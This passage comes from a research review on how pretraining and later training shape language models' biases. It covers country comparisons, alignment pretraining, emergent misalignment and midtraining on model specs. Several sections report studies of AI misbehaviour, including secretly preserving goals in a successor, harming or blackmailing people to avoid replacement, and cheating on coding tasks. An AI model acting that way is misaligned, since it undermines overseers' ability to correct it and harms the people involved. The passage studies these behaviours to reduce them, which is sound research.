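The constant $b_0$ measures the preference for a position in the prompt. OLMo 2's pretraining corpus mentions France about 212 million times and Brazil 67 million. If $b_1$ were 1 and the other coefficients 0, a model would choose France over Brazil with odds of 3.1 to 1, or 76% of the time. If $b_2$ were 1 and the others 0, it would choose France 6% of the time, because Brazil is about 15 times as large.

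Networks this small don't learn the comparison from natural text, so Chan and colleagues added artificial sentences that state which of two countries is larger. The table shows how the share of these sentences affected the phases over about 7,500 training steps.

| Comparison sentences | Choice by frequency | Choice by position | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | peaks at step 200, fades by 1,000 | until the end | never |
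| 0.01% | the same | until the end | never |
| 0.1% | the same | for a shorter period | from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | the same | no separate phase | within the first 1,000 steps |

The amount of task data determined how long the networks relied on position, but hardly affected their early reliance on frequency, which depended on how evenly the text mentioned different countries. In natural text, a few countries account for most mentions. When Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker and the correct comparison emerged earlier. When the artificial sentences also mentioned countries equally often, the frequency phase nearly vanished, although the conference abstract of *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* reports that it disappears. The abstract also gives the model size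 as 124 million parameters, probably because the same network is smaller with GPT-2's original vocabulary.

For comparisons of people's birth years, the strength of the frequency phase depended instead on the artificial sentences. Chan and colleagues suggest that these sentences had more influence because natural text mentions individual people less often than countries.

Larger countries tend to be mentioned more often (the logarithms of size and frequency have a correlation of 0.62), so frequency is a useful shortcut for size, and the corpus only partly separates the two. But this doesn't fully explain the early preference for frequent names. At the first checkpoint of OLMo 2 32B, frequency was also the main influence in eight of nine tasks where the correct answer was the smaller or earlier item, and in those tasks the more frequent name is usually wrong. The model seems to have favoured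 frequent names before it could interpret the question, which fits the earlier finding that models learn the frequencies of single words first.

To check for memorization, Chan and colleagues withheld a fifth of the country pairs from the artificial sentences. The network learned to compare the withheld pairs about as well as the others, so it had not merely memorized each answer. But it could have worked out a ranking from the pairs in its training data.

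All four sizes of OLMo 2 went through the frequency and position phases in the same order when comparing country sizes. After 84 billion tokens, the 32B model chose the second person named in 72.5% of birth-year pairs, whichever order the names were in. On country size, the 32B model began to rely on the correct comparison after about 400 billion tokens and the 13B model after about 1 trillion, while the 1B and 7B models never did. These results show that the phases also occur in large models, but Chan and colleagues did not alter OLMo's corpus, so whether word frequencies cause the phases there remains untested.

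### Pretraining on stories about AI

A language model's corpus contains many descriptions of AI systems, from science fiction to safety research. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether these descriptions affect what a model does when told that it is an AI. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, including midtraining. The first model's corpus had the natural amount of text about AI, and the second's had most of that text removed. The other two corpora combined the natural text with artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced a high-stakes choice. The AIs acted as their developers and users would want (aligned behaviour) in one corpus and against those wishes (misaligned behaviour) in the other.

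The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. One was whether an AI should design its successor to follow its developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety and the other 1,503 from a textbook. The artificial documents covered the scenarios in the first set but not the second.

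The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before and after post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The prompts used before post-training described the model as an AI. The results after post-training come from a similar prompt, "You are an AI assistant."

| Text about AI in the corpus | Before, articles | Before, textbook | After, articles | After, textbook |
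|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural amount | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

Adding aligned examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to the textbook questions and largely remained after post-training. When the prompt also told the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, the share of misaligned answers to article questions fell to 34% for the model trained on the natural text and 9% for the one trained with aligned examples. Post-training may have changed so little under the simpler prompt because its safety data mostly covered harmful requests from users, while the test covered deception and power-seeking by the AI.

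The evidence that misaligned examples make a model worse is much weaker. They raised the share of misaligned answers by only six points on article questions and not at all on textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on these examples chose misaligned answers less often than the one trained on the natural text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily in a model trained on more examples of it. However, models given misaligned documents only late in training were worse after post-training than the model trained on the natural text, which is clearer evidence of harm.

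A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned answer half the time. The model trained on the natural text chose it 45% of the time, which is close to random and may reflect a weak preference between the answers more than an attraction to misaligned behaviour. This model also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position. Tice and colleagues showed every question with the answers in both orders, which cancels this tendency on average but pulls the result towards 50%.

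### An alignment prior or a feature bias

Tice and colleagues measured what they call an alignment prior, the range of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a pretrained model draws on when it plays a particular character. In their measurements, the prompt identifies the speaker as an AI, and the model has learned what to expect from an AI from its pretraining text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarizes a related theory that a model learns many characters during pretraining and that post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant.

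This is a prior in the Bayesian sense, but the test does not establish a feature bias in the strict sense, because the alignment questions came without ambiguous examples to learn from. They measured the model's default behaviour. In the word-order study, the altered corpus was the ambiguous data, because phrases with one modifier are consistent with any order of two modifiers. The model's preference for one order reflects the inductive bias of a learner that started from random weights.

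Tice and colleagues came closer to testing how the four models learn with an experiment on emergent misalignment, the effect seen earlier with insecure code. They fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Bad medical advice is consistent with both a narrow rule, to give bad advice about medicine, and a broad one, to be harmful in general. All four models became broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining corpora consistently protected against this better than the others. The added documents therefore changed the models' default behaviour without clearly changing how they generalized from new examples.

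The corpus may affect such generalization in other cases. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned examples in the pretraining data of an artificial world. This had little effect on how widely misbehaviour spread after fine-tuning on an easy task. After fine-tuning on a hard task, the spread of misbehaviour to other areas, measured relative to its strength in the original area, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share increased.

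One could test directly for a feature bias by fine-tuning Tice and colleagues' four models on questions whose aligned answer is always the shorter one. Testing them on questions whose aligned answer is longer would show whether each model had learned to choose by alignment or by length. If the model pretrained on aligned examples needed fewer such questions in its fine-tuning data to learn the alignment rule, its corpus would have given it a feature bias as well as a default. Tice and colleagues have released the models, so this would require no new pretraining.

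### Side effects, seeds and model size

Removing one kind of text usually changes other things too. Tice and colleagues designed their filter to miss as little text about AI as possible, and it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining corpus. The flagged documents included articles on software, biology and the military, and many that used technical terms such as "neural networks". Tice and colleagues replaced them with random copies of the remaining documents, so the filtered model also trained on more repeated text. Its results may reflect this repetition or the loss of technical material as well as the absence of stories about AI. Chan and colleagues face a similar problem, because text that mentions every country equally often also covers different subjects.

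Rewriting sentences preserves more of the corpus than removing them, but it can repeat text. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld turned about 148,000 sentences into 664,000 variants, so the models were trained on the unchanged parts of those sentences several times. Filters can also miss examples, so Yang and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little, then checked a random sample of the remaining text by hand. The random removals in Dai and colleagues' study show how much accuracy falls merely because the corpus is smaller.

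Tice and colleagues trained only one model per corpus, so their error bars cover differences in the wording and order of the answers, not differences between training runs. The fall from 45% to 9% is probably too large to be caused by the random seed, but the rise from 45% to 51% could be. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, so five seeds for each of the four corpora would cost about $700,000. Repeating runs is more affordable with smaller models, and Dai and colleagues were able to train 270 to check their results.

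Findings from small models may not hold for larger ones. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that Tice and colleagues did not test the largest current models, the reasoning training those models receive, or realistic tasks in which a model acts as an agent. Only the two larger OLMo 2 models learned to compare countries correctly, so an experiment limited to small models could miss an effect of the corpus on a preference that only larger models develop.

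## How far later training changes the bias

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model to follow instructions before releasing it, and often train it further with reinforcement learning, so users encounter its biases only after these later stages. Experiments on later training mainly test whether a bias persists. If it stays the same when the fine-tuning data change, something in the earlier model must be responsible for it. Researchers also have to vary the earlier training to find out what that is.

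### Swapping instruction data between models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studies 32 cognitive biases, systematic departures from rational choice that people also show. In the example for anchoring, a model plays a quality manager who decides what share of the testing equipment to give to a new protocol. The control prompt asks only for a share, while the other prompt first asks whether it should be more than 74%. A model that picks a higher share than it did under the control prompt is anchoring on an irrelevant number. Bias scores run from −1 to 1. A score of 0 means the extra question made no systematic difference, and a negative score means it had the opposite effect to the one expected in people.

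The experimenters fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both Tulu-2, the instruction dataset originally used for OLMo, and Flan, the one originally used for T5. The paper calls this design cross-tuning. They trained each combination with three seeds, producing 12 models. If the instruction data create the biases, models that share a dataset should have similar bias scores, whereas a model's scores should change little between datasets if the biases come from the pretrained model.

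The table shows results for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by its logic. The scores are for logically valid arguments, and the scores after fine-tuning are averages over the three seeds.

| Pretrained model | Before fine-tuning | After Tulu-2 | After Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

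Before fine-tuning, neither model's score differs significantly from zero. After fine-tuning, the two models lean in opposite directions, and the direction depends on the pretrained model, not the fine-tuning dataset. A test of the pretrained models alone would have missed this difference, perhaps because they could not yet do the task well enough to show a bias. Itzhak and colleagues chose this bias because the public fine-tuned versions of OLMo and T5 already differed on it, so it is not a typical example.

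To compare all 32 biases at once, they treated each model's scores as a vector and measured the distances between vectors. They then grouped the models by pretrained model or by instruction data and calculated how well each grouping separated them. One measure is the silhouette score. If a model's average distance is $a$ to the others in its group and $b$ to those in the other group, its score is

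$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score is close to 1 for compact, well-separated groups and close to 0 when the grouping is uninformative. K-means, in the last row, is an algorithm that finds two groups without using information about how the models were trained.

| Grouping | Silhouette | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
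| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 1.203 | 1.334 |

Models trained from the same pretrained model are about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4% for models trained on the same instruction data. Only grouping by pretrained model was significantly better than shuffled labels. With scores for individual scenarios instead of averages, both groupings were significant, but grouping by pretrained model still separated the models better (0.066 against 0.034).

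Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. There is good evidence that it matters more than instruction data, but a silhouette score of 0.1 is low, so neither factor explains most of the variation. The fine-tuning seed explains some of it. Three copies of OLMo fine-tuned on Tulu-2 with different seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for the bias towards keeping the status quo.

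OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, training objective and size as well as in their pretraining text, so the swap traces the biases to pretraining but not to the corpus specifically. The same pattern appeared in six public models based on Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have much more similar designs. The main experiment used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones. This could have preserved more of the pretrained model's behaviour than ordinary fine-tuning would, but the six public models had gone through full fine-tuning and still showed the pattern.

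To isolate the effect of the pretraining corpus, researchers would have to pretrain copies of one architecture on different text and then fine-tune them all on the same instructions. Itzhak and colleagues considered that experiment too costly, but Tice and colleagues did essentially this with stories about AI. Most of the difference made by stories about aligned AI remained after identical post-training.

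### Emergent misalignment as a test of pretraining

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. When this happens, the model has learned a broad rule from examples that also fit a narrow one, which reveals an inductive bias. The apparent intent behind the examples also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that in the original 2025 experiments, the broad effect largely disappeared when the same insecure code was presented as material for a security course.

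If earlier training prepares a model to learn the broad rule, some trace of this should be present before fine-tuning begins. Nadaf looked for one by giving Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the answers are identical, the difference in activations reflects the description of the speaker. These differences lay in largely the same few directions across four unrelated subjects.

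Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the model already had a structure that could produce broad misalignment. It is weaker evidence about why training on a narrow bad behaviour causes broad misalignment, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Since Nadaf extracted the directions from an instruction-tuned model, either pretraining or instruction tuning could have created them. Repeating the extraction on the base model would help determine which.

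In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a pretrained model to predict which questions narrow fine-tuning would affect. After such fine-tuning, a model might score 73 out of 100 for harmlessness on one question and 99 on another. The researchers recorded the activations that each question produced before the fine-tuning and fitted a regression to predict the later scores. The activations explained 20 to 50% of the variance in those scores, whether they came from the pretrained model or from its instruction-tuned version. The pretrained model's own harmlessness scores were less informative, with an average correlation of about 0.3 with the later scores, which corresponds to 9% of the variance.

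Some questions may leave more room for harmful answers than others. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, the study that used an artificial world to vary pretraining data, supports this explanation. It had a language model judge, from the prompt alone, how much room each prompt left for a coherent harmful answer, and prompts with more room had higher rates of misalignment after fine-tuning. For example, a request for financial advice leaves much more room than a request to summarize a passage of mathematics. The activations may therefore predict the scores because they represent the kind of question, which almost any capable model's activations would do. If activations from an unrelated model predicted the scores equally well, the result would reveal little about this model's pretraining.

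Measured emergent misalignment also partly reflects the loss of what post-training added. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) measures the effect as the difference in alignment, on a ten-point scale, between models fine-tuned on insecure code and models fine-tuned on secure code. The difference was 3.1 points with one seed and 4.4 with another for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 1.3 and 2.3 for its base version. Models that were more aligned at the start tended to lose more alignment. A bias that came only from pretraining should not depend so much on post-training.

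Only two of the 12 open models in the study showed the effect with both seeds, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. Other kinds of training data, such as bad medical advice, can produce it in smaller models. Wen and colleagues found that the effect also varies between checkpoints of one pretraining run.

The bias a researcher infers can also depend on when fine-tuning stops. After 8 of 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task but was not yet measurably misaligned. It adopted the broad rule only with further training. Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the narrow data fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, and none produced a clearly better-aligned model with an equal or lower loss.

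### Changing the pretraining data first

None of these experiments changed the pretraining, so they cannot show that it caused the spread. The artificial-world study did change it. The experimenters trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on sequences of symbols, with tasks that each had two acceptable answers, such as the last item in a sequence or the first. They called one kind of answer aligned and the other misaligned, though neither is worse. After pretraining, they taught the model to give aligned answers everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give misaligned answers on one task in one subject area.

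For the easiest task, misalignment spread to other subject areas at a rate of 15 to 18%, whether misaligned answers had made up 32.5% or 100% of the pretraining data. For the hardest task, the rate rose from about 7% to 15% as that share increased. One possible reason is that a model handles a well-learned task with the same computation in every subject area, so a change in one area affects the others whatever the pretraining data contained. For a task it has learned poorly, the model may use separate computations for each area, so the pretraining data could have more effect.

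Because only the pretraining data varied, this is direct evidence that pretraining can affect how broadly a model generalizes from later training. It does not show that harmful text has this effect in a language model, since the labels "aligned" and "misaligned" were arbitrary. When Tice and colleagues pretrained models on aligned stories in natural language, the models showed no consistent resistance to emergent misalignment. The two results are compatible if giving bad advice is an easy task for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, but nobody has tested this.

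### Two midtraining results that seem to conflict

Midtraining is a less compute-intensive way to change what a model has learned before fine-tuning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, May 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, reported that midtraining can determine how a model interprets ambiguous examples. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave and why. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on artificial documents about a different spec. One spec explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by affordability, and the other explained the same preferences by a liking for American things.

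Both copies then trained on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The cheese conversations were consistent with either preference, and the later questions tested which one each copy had learned. Since the fine-tuning was identical, the midtraining documents must have caused the difference, which was consistent across four seeds. Models that trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed weaker preferences.

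The same method also improved behaviour in a more realistic test, in which a model acting as an email agent is informed that it may be replaced and can cause harm to prevent this. Combining documents about a spec with fine-tuning on simple conversations reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. The documents or the conversations alone had a much smaller effect.

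Two months earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI had reported much less encouraging results. It trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model, on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' stories about aligned AIs. It trained a second copy on the stories about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. It then trained all three with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

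On multiple-choice questions similar to the stories, the three copies ranked in the expected order. But in five of seven chat tests, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned stories scored similarly, and in one of the other two, the copy trained on misaligned stories did better. Both copies did at least as well as the one without stories, so the topic of the stories may have mattered more than what the AIs in them did. In tests of the models as agents, the average scores did not differ significantly. Outside the multiple-choice questions, additional reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the choice of stories.

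The most important difference between the studies may be the training that followed midtraining. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their models on examples that the spec explained, so the new bias could affect how the models interpreted them. In OpenAI's experiment, the later training was on mathematics and code, and the stories didn't suggest any particular way to interpret it. The closest comparison in the Anthropic study is therefore the condition with documents alone, which also had a much weaker effect.

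Another difference is that the specs gave reasons for behaviour, whereas the stories mostly described AIs making choices, though they also mentioned why the AI had rejected the alternative. Li and colleagues found that giving reasons helps. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own policies to justify harm in 20% of cases with a spec that contained only rules, 12% with more detailed rules but no explanations, and 2% when the spec explained the values behind the rules. The amount of text does not explain the contrast between the Anthropic and OpenAI results, because the Anthropic experiments that varied the amount of fine-tuning used only 41 million tokens of documents, far fewer than OpenAI used.

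OpenAI also gave its models much more general training between the documents and the tests. In the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a member of the team explains that the email-agent tests started from models that had already been instruction-tuned. The documents therefore came late, with little training afterwards to weaken their effect. Even so, the documents' advantage on Qwen3-32B disappeared when fine-tuning used up to 80,000 examples with written reasoning, although harmful actions were by then so rare that the test could hardly detect a difference.

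The range of tests may explain some of the remaining disagreement. The Anthropic spec directly addressed self-preservation, which the email-agent test measures, while OpenAI's tests also covered problems such as cheating on impossible coding tasks. The OpenAI test most similar to the email-agent test, in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid replacement, comes from the same earlier work. On that test, the copy trained on aligned stories behaved better than the one trained on misaligned stories, which agrees in direction with Anthropic's result.

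### Varying the later training in one setting

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) varied the later training while keeping the midtraining fixed. The models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, which favours qualified crews with the fewest voyages that year and never mentions cost. Others trained on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. In the ambiguous fine-tuning data, both rules selected the same crew.

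When the rules disagreed, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, followed the charter in 90% of cases after the first kind of midtraining and chose the cheapest crew in 92% after the second. This confirms the cheese result in a larger model. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples (2%) with counterexamples to the midtrained rule reduced the charter-following rate to 13% and the cheapest-crew rate to 46%.

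The odds of following the midtrained rule fell about 60-fold for the charter and 13-fold for the cheapest crew. The drop may have been smaller for the cheapest crew because the model already had a bias towards low cost before midtraining, which Baines and colleagues consider plausible. A few counterexamples were enough to overcome a bias from 190 million tokens of midtraining.

The reversal did not show in ordinary conversation. After the counterexamples, the charter model mostly stopped following the charter, but it could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. Asking a model about its principles is therefore a poor way to test whether a bias has survived.

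Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of midtraining even when the training data contained no counterexamples. In Gemma-4-26B, midtraining on the charter increased charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous data. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of data without written reasoning, the increase was 8 points, and the models mostly chose the cheapest crew. With written reasoning, the midtrained model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

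The simple Bayesian picture does not predict this shift, because both rules earned the same reward. The shift may have occurred because comparing prices is easier than applying several clauses of a charter. In earlier experiments with GPT-2, reinforcement learning favoured features that were easier to extract. The result supports the idea that the type of later training explains much of the contrast between the Anthropic and OpenAI studies. However, the evidence comes from one model, and most conditions in the study used a single seed.

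Midtraining also had a limited effect on rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. When the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, but Gemma-3-27B's only from 26% to 37%. In another test, models were first trained on documents about an invented "Python 4" and then fine-tuned on solutions that used four of its rules. As fine-tuning went on, they used the other four rules less. Fine-tuning can weaken a preference even without examples against it.

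### Measuring generalization propensities

Most of these studies use their own training data and tests, so their results are hard to combine. *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* proposes a common set of tests for "generalization propensities", meaning which of several behaviours a model tends to learn when all of them achieve a similar loss. Each test would pair a narrow training dataset with a measurement of some broader trait. For example, researchers could fine-tune a model on insecure code and then ask it unrelated questions. They would run many such tests on a model to build a profile, then check how interventions such as filtering the pretraining data change it.

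This definition is close to that of inductive bias, but the proposal mostly avoids the older term. In the online discussion, one reader objects that research on inductive bias usually concerns much simpler properties than scheming or following a developer's intent. The author agrees and wants to study the more complex traits directly, while still drawing on the older research for ideas. One idea is that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it can reuse existing circuitry. Another is that some behaviours may be "sticky", meaning that further fine-tuning does not easily remove them.

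The feature-strength study is already a large set of this kind for simple features, with 1,326 contests between pairs of features. There is no equivalent for broader traits. *Training Model to Predict Its Own Generalization* describes a method for predicting the results of fine-tuning without running it, but reports that there were too few hard-to-predict cases to test the method properly.

Researchers could separate where a bias originates from how far it persists by running the same tests at every stage of training on models with different pretraining. Suppose two copies of a model, pretrained on different corpora, favour the intended rule by 2.0 and 0.5 nats when fine-tuned on the same ambiguous data, so that the corpora account for a gap of 1.5 nats. If both copies then go through the same midtraining and reinforcement learning, and the test now gives 1.2 and 0.9 nats, the gap has shrunk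 to 0.3 nats, a fifth of the original effect. Testing only the finished models would suggest that the corpora had hardly mattered. Later training can also widen a gap, as it did with belief bias, where OLMo and T5 had similar scores until they were fine-tuned.
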